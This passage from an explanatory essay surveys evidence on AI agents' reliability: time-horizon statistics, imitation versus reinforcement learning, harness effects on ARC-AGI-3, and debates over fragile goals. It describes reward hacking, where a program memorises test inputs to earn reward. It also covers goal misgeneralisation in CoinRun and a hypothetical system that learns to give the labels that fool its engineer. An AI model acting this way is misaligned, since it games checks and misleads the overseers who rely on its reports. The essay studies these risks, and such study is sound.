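Zhao objects that a gradual decline in success across tasks of increasing length is little evidence of what happens within one task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the rest. Its overall success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks, 37% on five-hour tasks and 34% on six-hour tasks. The hazard is constant on every task, but someone who treated all the tasks as alike would conclude that it falls, with 28% of attempts failing in the first hour and only about 9% of the survivors failing in the sixth. It appears to fall because the longer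 tasks that the agent completes are mostly those with the ten-hour half-life.

Agents' results differ widely between tasks of similar length. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a calculation that in 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the outcomes were independent. Compounding a single average error rate does not account for this pattern.

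Zhao proves that if β is 1 or less, METR's curve is compatible with a constant hazard within every task, and also with a rising one. Repeated runs can help tell them apart. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice on a task of length *t* is exactly as likely as succeeding once on a similar task of length 2*t*. This remains true for a mixture of easy and hard tasks. If the hazard rises, the second half of the longer task carries a higher risk of failure than the first, so two short successes are more likely than one long one.

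For all five frontier models Zhao examined, two successes were more likely in the first version of METR's data than a constant or falling hazard would allow. In the newer version, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer, which these data can't confirm. The same pattern could appear without any rise in the hazard if human time is only a loose guide to difficulty.

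The time a task takes humans seems to be an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Testing directly whether an agent becomes more error-prone as it works requires varying the length of a single task, as Sinha and colleagues did.

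### How far the time horizons can be trusted

The tasks an AI system completes half the time can be much longer than those it completes reliably. METR originally put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Ord's model would have predicted an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address reliability at all.

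METR replies in part that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate, doubling every 207 and 204 days respectively in its original paper. That supports the optimistic reading of the formula, but it also means the gap isn't closing. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon and both double every seven months, models reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about 16 months after they reach 50%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

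The longest horizons are also imprecise. METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of five to 66 hours. Estimating an upper limit requires enough tasks that the model fails, and few remained. Human completion times were another weakness, since METR (2026) had measured them for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

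The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans changed the doubling times by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 2026 update to its tests. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the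 designs useful.

Reliable horizons on everyday work may be much shorter than METR's benchmark suggests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, where projections from the benchmark would give several hours. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and a specialist who knows the project may need only a tenth as long.

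Accumulating errors also make a poor explanation for Naam's figure for OpenAI. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, 80% success on 16-minute tasks would mean about 8% on three-hour tasks, far below the 46% that OpenAI reports for tasks of two to four hours. OpenAI's agents fail on many short tasks and complete many long ones. Their success depends heavily on the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

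## Whether learning from outcomes removes the limits of imitation

In the running-total test, earlier errors did not affect models trained through reinforcement learning to think before answering. If imitation causes this kind of brittleness, the brittleness may fade as developers rely more on learning from outcomes.

Imitation trains a model to match what a demonstrator did in the situations the demonstrator reached. The loss has one term for each token the demonstrator wrote, so it does not directly train the model to recover from mistakes the demonstrator never made, or to succeed at tasks nobody has demonstrated. The model can still learn to do these things, but only by generalising from other examples.

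Critics often claim more broadly that an imitator can't exceed its demonstrator, that it copies style without skill, and that it can't keep learning while in use.

### Exceeding the demonstrators

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next character in records of online chess games between players rated no higher than a chosen limit. The training data contained only the moves and results. A model trained on players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,500, and so did one trained on players rated up to 1,300.

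The improvement depended on how the models chose their moves. Suppose that in some position players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among six bad ones. A perfect imitator would do the same. Engineers can make it favour its most likely moves by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling, where τ is the "temperature". At a temperature of 0.5, the imitator plays the best move 73% of the time, and near zero it almost always does, in effect taking a majority vote among the players it learned from.

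Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, an exact imitator can't beat its best demonstrator, because its expected result is the average of the demonstrators' results. Lowering the temperature helps only if the demonstrators make different mistakes. If 60% of chess players make the same mistake in a position, the low-temperature model will make it nearly every time. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform them, and the researchers found that outperforming the demonstrators requires varied data.

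The claim therefore doesn't always hold. Pooling can remove errors that vary from player to player, but it won't find a good move that hardly anyone plays.

### Copying a stronger model

The best-known evidence for "style without skill" is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), in which Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and programming, the models did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong.

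The same study shows that imitation can transfer skill, since training on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one kind of factual question greatly improved accuracy on such questions. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take far more varied data or a better starting model. Their result applies to small models trained on data with limited coverage, and is a poor guide to what imitation can do in 2026.

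Developers now often train models on the written reasoning of stronger ones. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) found that as this training continued, models solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer when they had many attempts. The researchers trace the decline to points where several next steps look equally reasonable and the demonstration includes no reason for the one taken.

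To test this, they trained models to find a path through a branching network. When the demonstrations ran forwards from the start, the models had to choose a branch without seeing where it led, and became very confident in wrong branches as well as right ones. When the same solutions ran backwards from the target, the models had no choice to make and the loss disappeared.

Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning were also sensitive to the first word of their own output. Starting with "Okay" tended to produce longer reasoning with more checking, while "To" tended to produce a direct answer. Forcing the more careful style raised performance on arithmetic in unusual number bases by up to 60%, so the models had the skill but often failed to use it. The loss in the network task also appeared under reinforcement learning, so imitation is not its only cause.

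### Learning after release

The parameters of most language models stay fixed after release. A model can still pick up a rule from the current conversation, but the effect ends when that text is no longer in its input. This limit applies whether a model learned by imitation or from outcomes, because in both cases its parameters stop changing when its developers stop training it.

### Training on the system's own attempts

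Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so the training distribution includes the model's mistakes and the situations they lead to. DAgger has the same advantage but needs an expert to label those situations.

In one common method, GRPO, the model attempts each question several times. Attempt *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and then receives the score

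*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and training makes attempts with positive scores more likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight. At one success in a thousand, the chance is 0.8%.

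Learning from outcomes usually needs imitation first. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) found that learning from outcomes was ineffective when a model reasoned too poorly before training. On questions about what would have happened if circumstances had been different, the models did not attempt the method the researchers were looking for, either before or after training.

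### Does it generalise better?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example answers. One task was to use arithmetic to make 24 from the values of four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to follow directions through a city. The model gave its moves as compass directions in training and as "left" or "right" in the test. The prompt always included the current rule.

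The table gives success rates for the card game and accuracy per step for navigation, both under the new rule.

| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Supervised training severely hurt the model's performance, but reinforcement learning improved it only modestly, and even then the model failed at least 85% of the card problems. Chu and colleagues also had to do some supervised training first so that the model would answer in a usable format.

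Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that the damage came from the training examples. Because the instructions never changed during training, a model could ignore them without any increase in loss. They checked this with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They told a trained model to answer with numbers but scored it as if the original words were still required, and it succeeded 93% of the time. The model could still solve the puzzle but wasn't following the new instructions.

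They then used random words for the four moves in each training example, and in some versions added written reasoning. These are the results for a Qwen model:

| Training | Original puzzle | Moves renamed, three versions | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Answers, varied instructions | 91% | 84–92% | 9% |
| Written reasoning | 100% | 22–80% | 28% |
| Written reasoning, varied instructions | 100% | 97–100% | 40% |
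| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 55–76% | 10% |

Imitation with both changes did best, but it depended on reinforcement learning. A model that had already learned the task from outcomes wrote the reasoning, and Lin and colleagues kept only the correct examples.

In a larger comparison, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training on one correct solution per problem did worse. But reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem, so the researchers also tried supervised training with eight per problem, about 138,000 in all, including wrong ones. Supervised training then did about as well as reinforcement learning or better. The best mixture took 90% of its examples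 from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a stronger model.

The larger sets contained more of the rare ways to solve a problem, and Hou and colleagues think this explains the improvement. Some of the differences may come from formatting instead. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, one model trained by imitation scored 1.1%, far below chance. It may have known many of the answers but failed to state them in the expected form.

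These results suggest that the advantage of reinforcement learning comes largely from the examples it generates. Once one system has found solutions by trial and error, a second model can gain much of the benefit by imitating them.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned whether reinforcement learning finds new solutions at all. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with many. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

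For example, the original model might solve one problem on 5% of attempts and another on 2%, and training might change these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy on one attempt would then rise from 3.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that the original version of a small model, when allowed up to 64 attempts, solved all 29 problems that the model had got right only after reinforcement learning.

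Learning from outcomes can also change only a few of a model's token choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had an original model answer 120 competition problems, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the original model start with "Alright" alone produced about a third of the gain. But 4% is still roughly 250 tokens per answer, and each can change the rest of the answer.

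However, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes work in which long training with periodic resets led models to strategies absent from the original model. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that one model trained this way coloured difficult graphs correctly on 96% of first attempts, up from 12%. In its comparisons, trained models could still solve about 93% to 99% of the problems the original models could, but they generally gained fewer solvable problems than they lost.

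Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making existing skills more reliable can let a model solve new problems. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time and can't correct errors, it completes a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 attempts. At 98% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. The model has learned no new step, but a user would reasonably say it can now solve a problem it couldn't before.

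Most of these experiments used small open models and limited training, so they don't show what the limits are for frontier systems. In Go, KataGo's superhuman play shows that learning from outcomes can produce skill well beyond that in human examples.

### Dependence on the reward and the practice tasks

KataGo's training depended on the situations its own play produced instead of on a demonstrator. The cyclic attack worked because it led to positions that were rare in that play.

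The scoring rule can also fail. *Beyond the Black Box* describes reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward, as a persistent concern. If programs earn a reward for passing ten tests, one that recognises the ten inputs and returns stored answers earns as much as a correct program. It then fails on an eleventh input for the same task.

Many kinds of work can't be scored quickly and accurately. METR found that models still do worse on work that requires judgement. We would expect this if training works best on tasks that can be checked, though it could have other causes.

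### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can learn something new without instructions. It consists of simple turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, while every frontier model scored below 1% in March 2026.

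The score for each level depends on efficiency:

min(1, (human actions / AI actions)²)

The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players, and later levels count for more in the score. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. A model could score 63% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human, or by matching the human on some levels and failing others.

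| Date (2026) | Model | Software around the model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | ARC Prize's | 0.37% |
| By July | GPT-5.5 | ARC Prize's | 0.43% |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | ARC Prize's | 1.5% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Standard harness | 62.7% |
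| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports the scores that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol got with ARC Prize's software. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports the result for Opus 5.

A harness is the software that passes information between a model and its task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol benefited from similar features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that with them it solved all six levels of a game whose first level no frontier model had passed on the official leaderboard.

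The 37-point difference between Astra's scores shows that performance depends on both the model and its software. Astra could learn nearly all of these games, but without access to its earlier reasoning it often learned them less efficiently or not at all. More thinking partly made up for this, raising its score with the Standard harness from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium upwards.

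This is a form of brittleness, since the score drops even though the games stay the same. But it is milder than failing over a typo, because the change removes useful information. A person who had to rely on brief notes after every move would probably do worse too.

Some harnesses, the software built around a model, contain all or most of the answer to the problem. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, objects to such harnesses but accepts general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

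Familiarity with the ARC-AGI-3 format may also have helped. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it scored below the older model on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. This is some evidence that Opus 5 had practiced on similar puzzles, though not that it had trained on the test itself. ARC-AGI-3 was also public before Astra's release, so Astra's score may overstate how well it would learn a completely different kind of game.

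Even so, the results show that a language model can learn unfamiliar games. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

### Unsolved mathematics

An open problem is a stricter test of whether a system can go beyond demonstrations, because nobody has a solution to copy. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been working on since the 1970s. The conjecture is, roughly, that any network that stays connected when any one link is removed has a collection of loops that uses every link exactly twice.

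OpenAI has published a proof, so specialists can check each step without trusting the model. The announcement is a company's claim about its own product, and the result deserves full weight only if independent specialists confirm the proof. Alberto also credits recent models with refuting a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A refutation is often easier to verify because a single counterexample is enough.

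If the proof is correct, the model produced something no demonstrator had shown it. It would still be unclear how much learning from outcomes contributed, because the model also learned from a great deal of human mathematics. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to learning from outcomes, since a program can check many answers and formal proofs.

### The debate over learning from experience

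In a 2025 essay, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton wrote that AI is entering an "era of experience". They argued that human data alone will not take AI far beyond human knowledge, and that agents should learn from long streams of their own interaction, with rewards based on effects in the world. The Go programs' results support this view, as does the finding by Hou and colleagues that examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning made up most of the best training mixture.

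The best reply is that every game of Go ends with an exact score, and a program can safely play millions of games while it is still a beginner. A company's strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and the result also depends on many other things. Current language models also need to learn from human text before they are good enough for trial and error to work.

LeCun is more sceptical of reinforcement learning, which he has compared to the cherry on a cake. He thinks it needs too many attempts to be the main source of intelligence. He wants systems to learn how the world works, mostly by observing it, and then use that knowledge to plan.

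Astra's behaviour partly answers LeCun's doubts about language models. ARC Prize reports that Astra represented unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the situation and plan its moves. Astra therefore built a model of a world during the game. But the games are small and have exact rules, whereas LeCun is mainly concerned with the physical world, where robots still struggle when somebody moves a camera.

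Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes reliability from robustness. He accepts that developers might make a language model almost perfectly reliable at a particular task in familiar conditions, but expects it to fail more often in strange ones, as a car tested on a dry indoor track may fail at speed in cold rain. He is especially concerned with AI that could run a company for years without help, in circumstances nobody could reproduce in a test. He doubts that language models will become that kind of AI, partly because they do not keep learning as people do.

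One reply is that reliable performance on narrow tasks is valuable even if it doesn't solve the larger problem. A more direct reply is that Astra learned new games in ARC-AGI-3 during use, without any change to its parameters. Saved reasoning and condensed histories might extend this learning to longer work. But the games are far shorter than a career, and Astra scored lower with the Standard harness, which shows how much performance can depend on what the software preserves. A stronger test would give a model months of unfamiliar work in which later tasks depend on lessons from earlier ones, and compare its progress with a new employee's.

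## The claim that AI designs are fragile

People who call AI designs fragile can mean three different things:

- A design is fragile to unfamiliar inputs if it is brittle in the sense described earlier.
- It is fragile to modification if changes tend to break it, or if it becomes harder to change with age.
- It is fragile to errors in its aim if a small mistake in what the system pursues makes the results far worse.

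A system can have any of these weaknesses without the others. A payroll program might handle every input correctly and still be so tangled that any edit risks breaking it. A delivery system might work in any weather and be easy to update, but one wrong entry could send a parcel to Newcastle in Australia instead of the one in England. Failures caused by typos or moved cameras are therefore weak evidence about how a system would respond to retraining, or how much harm a slightly wrong goal would do.

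### Ageing software

The economist Robin Hanson argues that complex systems usually decay as they adapt. A mechanic can keep a car running by replacing worn parts, because the parts are separate. When programmers adapt a large program to new needs, their changes rarely form separate pieces that can be replaced later. The program becomes harder to change, until writing a new one is cheaper than repairing it. Hanson sees the same pattern in firms, legal systems and human brains. Reorganising old code can slow the decay, but he thinks programmers stop it mainly in programs that are small and simple, have stable surroundings or get enormous amounts of redesign.

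Hanson expects artificial minds to age too, and he doubts predictions of a superintelligence that improves itself forever while preserving its values. His argument is about how designers' own changes affect a system, whereas highly optimized tolerance concerns disturbances a designer did not plan for.

One reply is that a trained model does not have to adapt. Its parameters are numbers in a file, and a copy will behave in ten years as it does today. Developers can also train a replacement from random parameters on newer data, which would inherit none of the old model's structure, although the software around it would still age. Hanson himself points out that some species have stayed adaptable for very long periods, even though their members age. He suspects that species sacrifice a lot to do this. If so, people could probably keep artificial minds adaptable too, with some sacrifice.

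This reply is weaker when developers keep training the same model in stages. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how earlier goals affect later ones. They trained small networks to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of each network on a second object. They put each of the 108 resulting agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first.

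Preferences from the first stage persisted. An agent trained on red crosses and then on black rings would still tend to value crosses. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent learned much less about the new feature. For example, an agent that already sought red things would learn little about rings from red rings, presumably because the colour was enough to guide it. Old learning hindered new learning, which gives Hanson's view some support. But the agents did not break down, and retraining from random parameters would have removed the effect.

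### The argument from fragile goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warned in a 2025 book that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and so cannot choose what those systems will end up pursuing. A version of their argument that relies on fragility has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training settles a system's behaviour only for the conditions that training and testing cover.
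2. Learned functions contain errors, and a strong enough search will find them.
3. A powerful system whose goals are slightly wrong will produce very bad results.
4. Good behaviour that a system learned by imitating people may therefore not survive a large increase in its power.

Zack Davis presents both sides in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between the pessimist Doomimir and the optimist Simplicia. Doomimir compares a language model to an actress who plays a drunk while sober, because her performance does not reveal what she wants. Simplicia replies that the actress is harmless as long as she stays in character, and that any hidden difference must affect her behaviour under some conditions. Doomimir answers that those conditions may come too late, and gives the example of a con man who pays back five dollars in the hope of borrowing more.

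### Running past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened with several random seeds.

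The reward was correct, but in training the agent earned as much by running right as by going for the coin, and running right seems to have been easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its training was meant to teach. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

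A score can look like partial success until it is compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent used to estimate how often a player gets the coin in passing collected it in 55.50%.

Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it, and doing so more often helped further. Varying the reward's position was less effective in a maze game where the reward was cheese in the top right corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in an area around that corner, the agents still used location as a guide until the area was quite large.

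By a rough calculation, such variety changes the average reward very little. Suppose an agent that always runs right gets every coin at the end of a level and 55.5% of the others. If 2% of levels have a randomly placed coin, it collects 99.1% of all coins, less than one percentage point below an agent that always reaches the coin.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a training objective that gives rare levels more influence. An agent's regret is the difference between the best achievable score and its own. Training looks for the policy π that minimises expected regret on the worst possible mix of levels:

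min over π of max over mixes of E[best score − score of π]

For the agent that runs right, the shortfall rises from 0.9 points to 44.5 under the worst mix, in which all the coins are randomly placed. The paper proves, in its setting, that an agent can misgeneralise while nearly maximising average reward but not while nearly minimising the worst regret. In its experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly varied levels, although they did not always find the ideal policy. They still need some levels where the intended goal and its substitute lead to different results.

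Simplicia thinks CoinRun gives little cause for alarm, since the failure makes sense in hindsight and a little variety fixes it. Doomimir asks whether anyone could have predicted this particular failure, as developers of a very powerful system would have to. Another of Langosco and colleagues' results supports him. Two parts of their agent, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward, had learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic gave its highest values to places beside the wall at the end of the level, but when the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

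Language models can make similar mistakes. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave the model Gopher ten examples of evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each example had exactly two unknowns, whose values the model had to get from the user. Gopher then coped with expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, it first responded, "What's 6?"

A more serious ambiguity concerns honesty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a system trained on labels that are always correct. The system could learn to give the correct label or the label its human engineer would give. Both policies give the correct labels in training, but they give different labels whenever something fools the engineer.

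### Solutions that different networks share

Even when more than one function fits the data, training can strongly favour some over others. Simplicia's main example is modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 5 = 3.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarises work by Nanda and colleagues on a small network that learned addition modulo 113. The network in effect places the numbers around circles, so that adding becomes rotating. For each possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b*, it computes

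cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*))

at several frequencies ω, each a whole multiple of 2π/113. The cosine is 1 at every frequency when *c* is right. An answer that is wrong by one still gets 0.998 at the lowest frequency, but it gets −0.61 at 40 times that frequency, so combining frequencies separates the right answer from its neighbours. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. After training on only some of them, a network can answer the others correctly too.

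Some other networks solve the same problem using the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, 2 and 4, 1 and 5, and 8 and 10 all add up to 6, since 18 wraps around to 6. The midpoints of these pairs all lie on the line from 3 to 9, so that line identifies the sum. Researchers call the rotation method "clock" and the midpoint method "pizza".

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) distinguishes clock networks from pizza networks with a measure that earlier work put at 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network. The networks it checked scored between 0.976 and 0.990 for every learning rule and random seed, so all of them were closer to the clock network's score. Chance still affects the details, since a network's random starting parameters determine which frequencies it uses, according to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026).

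Doomimir finds these results unsurprising and doubts that they extend to goodness. Every modular addition question has one right answer, and the test questions come from the same small set as the training questions, so the task involves no distribution shift like moving the coin to a new place.

Simplicia's second example is less tidy. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers. Two programs, word2vec and FastText, produced lists from different datasets that looked completely different. But researchers can choose some shared words as anchors and describe every other word by its similarity to each anchor, using

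(*u*·*v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

where *u* and *v* are the two words' lists. This number stays the same if someone rotates all the lists together. Described this way, the two sets of embeddings look extremely similar, the dialogue reports. Ordinary English usage seems to determine how the words relate to one another, though not the numbers themselves.

These examples are good evidence that training does not pick at random from all the functions that fit the data, but they do not show that networks converge on what people intended. The CoinRun agents also converged, but on running right, and different image classifiers often converge on the same faint patterns. If an unintended goal is easier to learn than the intended one, consistent training will reliably produce the unintended one. But researchers can study a consistent mistake in a few training runs and check whether changing the data corrects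 it.

Simplicia also points out that networks can learn despite wrong labels. A network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one. If the random labels are spread evenly, each of the ten digits gets two, and the correct digit also gets the true label, so the correct digit is still the most common label. This tolerance for random errors protects against careless human raters but not against consistent bias. If most raters prefer flattery to accuracy, flattery gets the most approval, and more ratings with the same bias will not correct this.

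### Errors that a strong search can find

Davis argues in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that a learned function can be right almost every time and still be unsafe to optimise. Suppose a function rates plans, and one plan in ten million is terrible but gets a higher rating than any good plan. A system that considers 1,000 random plans and takes the highest-rated one has a 0.01% chance of choosing a terrible plan. If it considers 100 million, the chance is above 99.99%, because a larger search of the same function is more likely to find one of its errors.

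An experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, which Davis describes, shows how hard such errors can be to detect. A network had to tell whether a point in a space with many dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. After training on a million points, it made no mistakes on ten million new ones. Yet most axes of the boundary it had learned were too short or too long, so it would misclassify some points on the spheres. A random point usually lies a little way along every axis, so these errors average out. Someone looking for a mistake could instead choose a point along a single bad axis.

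In 2018 Yudkowsky predicted that no realistic amount of computing power would rid learned functions of errors of this kind, which he called "squiggles". Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data.

Davis thinks later evidence suggests that the squiggles may be fixable. He cites Gaziv and colleagues, who trained image classifiers to resist small changes to an image and then searched for larger ones that still fooled them. The largest changes measured 30, on a scale where two ordinary photographs differ by about 130. These changes also affected the judgement of people who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size did not. People therefore share some of the classifiers' remaining errors.

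A commenter on Davis's essay replies that adversarial training requires engineers to specify which changes an attacker may make and to know the right answers after those changes. They can do this for photographs, but perhaps not for plans devised by a system much more intelligent than they are. In the Go experiments, new attackers kept getting past the defences, which is also a reason for caution.

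The danger also depends on how a system uses the ratings. If it picked at random from the top 1% of plans, each choice would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being terrible, however many plans it considered. Over 100,000 choices, it would still have a 63% chance of making at least one terrible one. It would also usually miss the best plan. A model that only predicts the next action may not compare plans at all. Doomimir expects this to change, because he thinks any system capable of powerful thinking will use a general search that can serve almost any goal.

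### How much a small error costs

Finding an error in a system's goals would matter less if small errors had small effects. Yudkowsky has argued that human values have many parts and that a future shaped by goals without them would contain almost nothing of value. For instance, Davis writes that a powerful agent that valued experience but had no equivalent of boredom would presumably fill the universe with repetitions of whichever experience it rated highest.

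Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, doubts the claim that any gap, however small, between a system's goals and what is truly good would be enough to lose everything. She notes that image generators easily produce realistic faces. A programmer writing rules for drawing a face might forget the nostrils, but a program that learns from photographs includes them.

Part of the disagreement is about how the parts of value combine. Suppose there are ten parts, and a system gets each of them 90% right. The result is 90% as good as possible if the parts add up, but about 35% as good as possible if they multiply. If nine parts are perfect and one is missing, adding gives 90% and multiplying gives zero. Nobody knows which calculation is closer to the truth, and some parts may be essential while others are not.

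The example of faces is also limited, because a generator produces typical faces, while an agent that searches for the highest-rated outcome may find one quite unlike anything in its training data.

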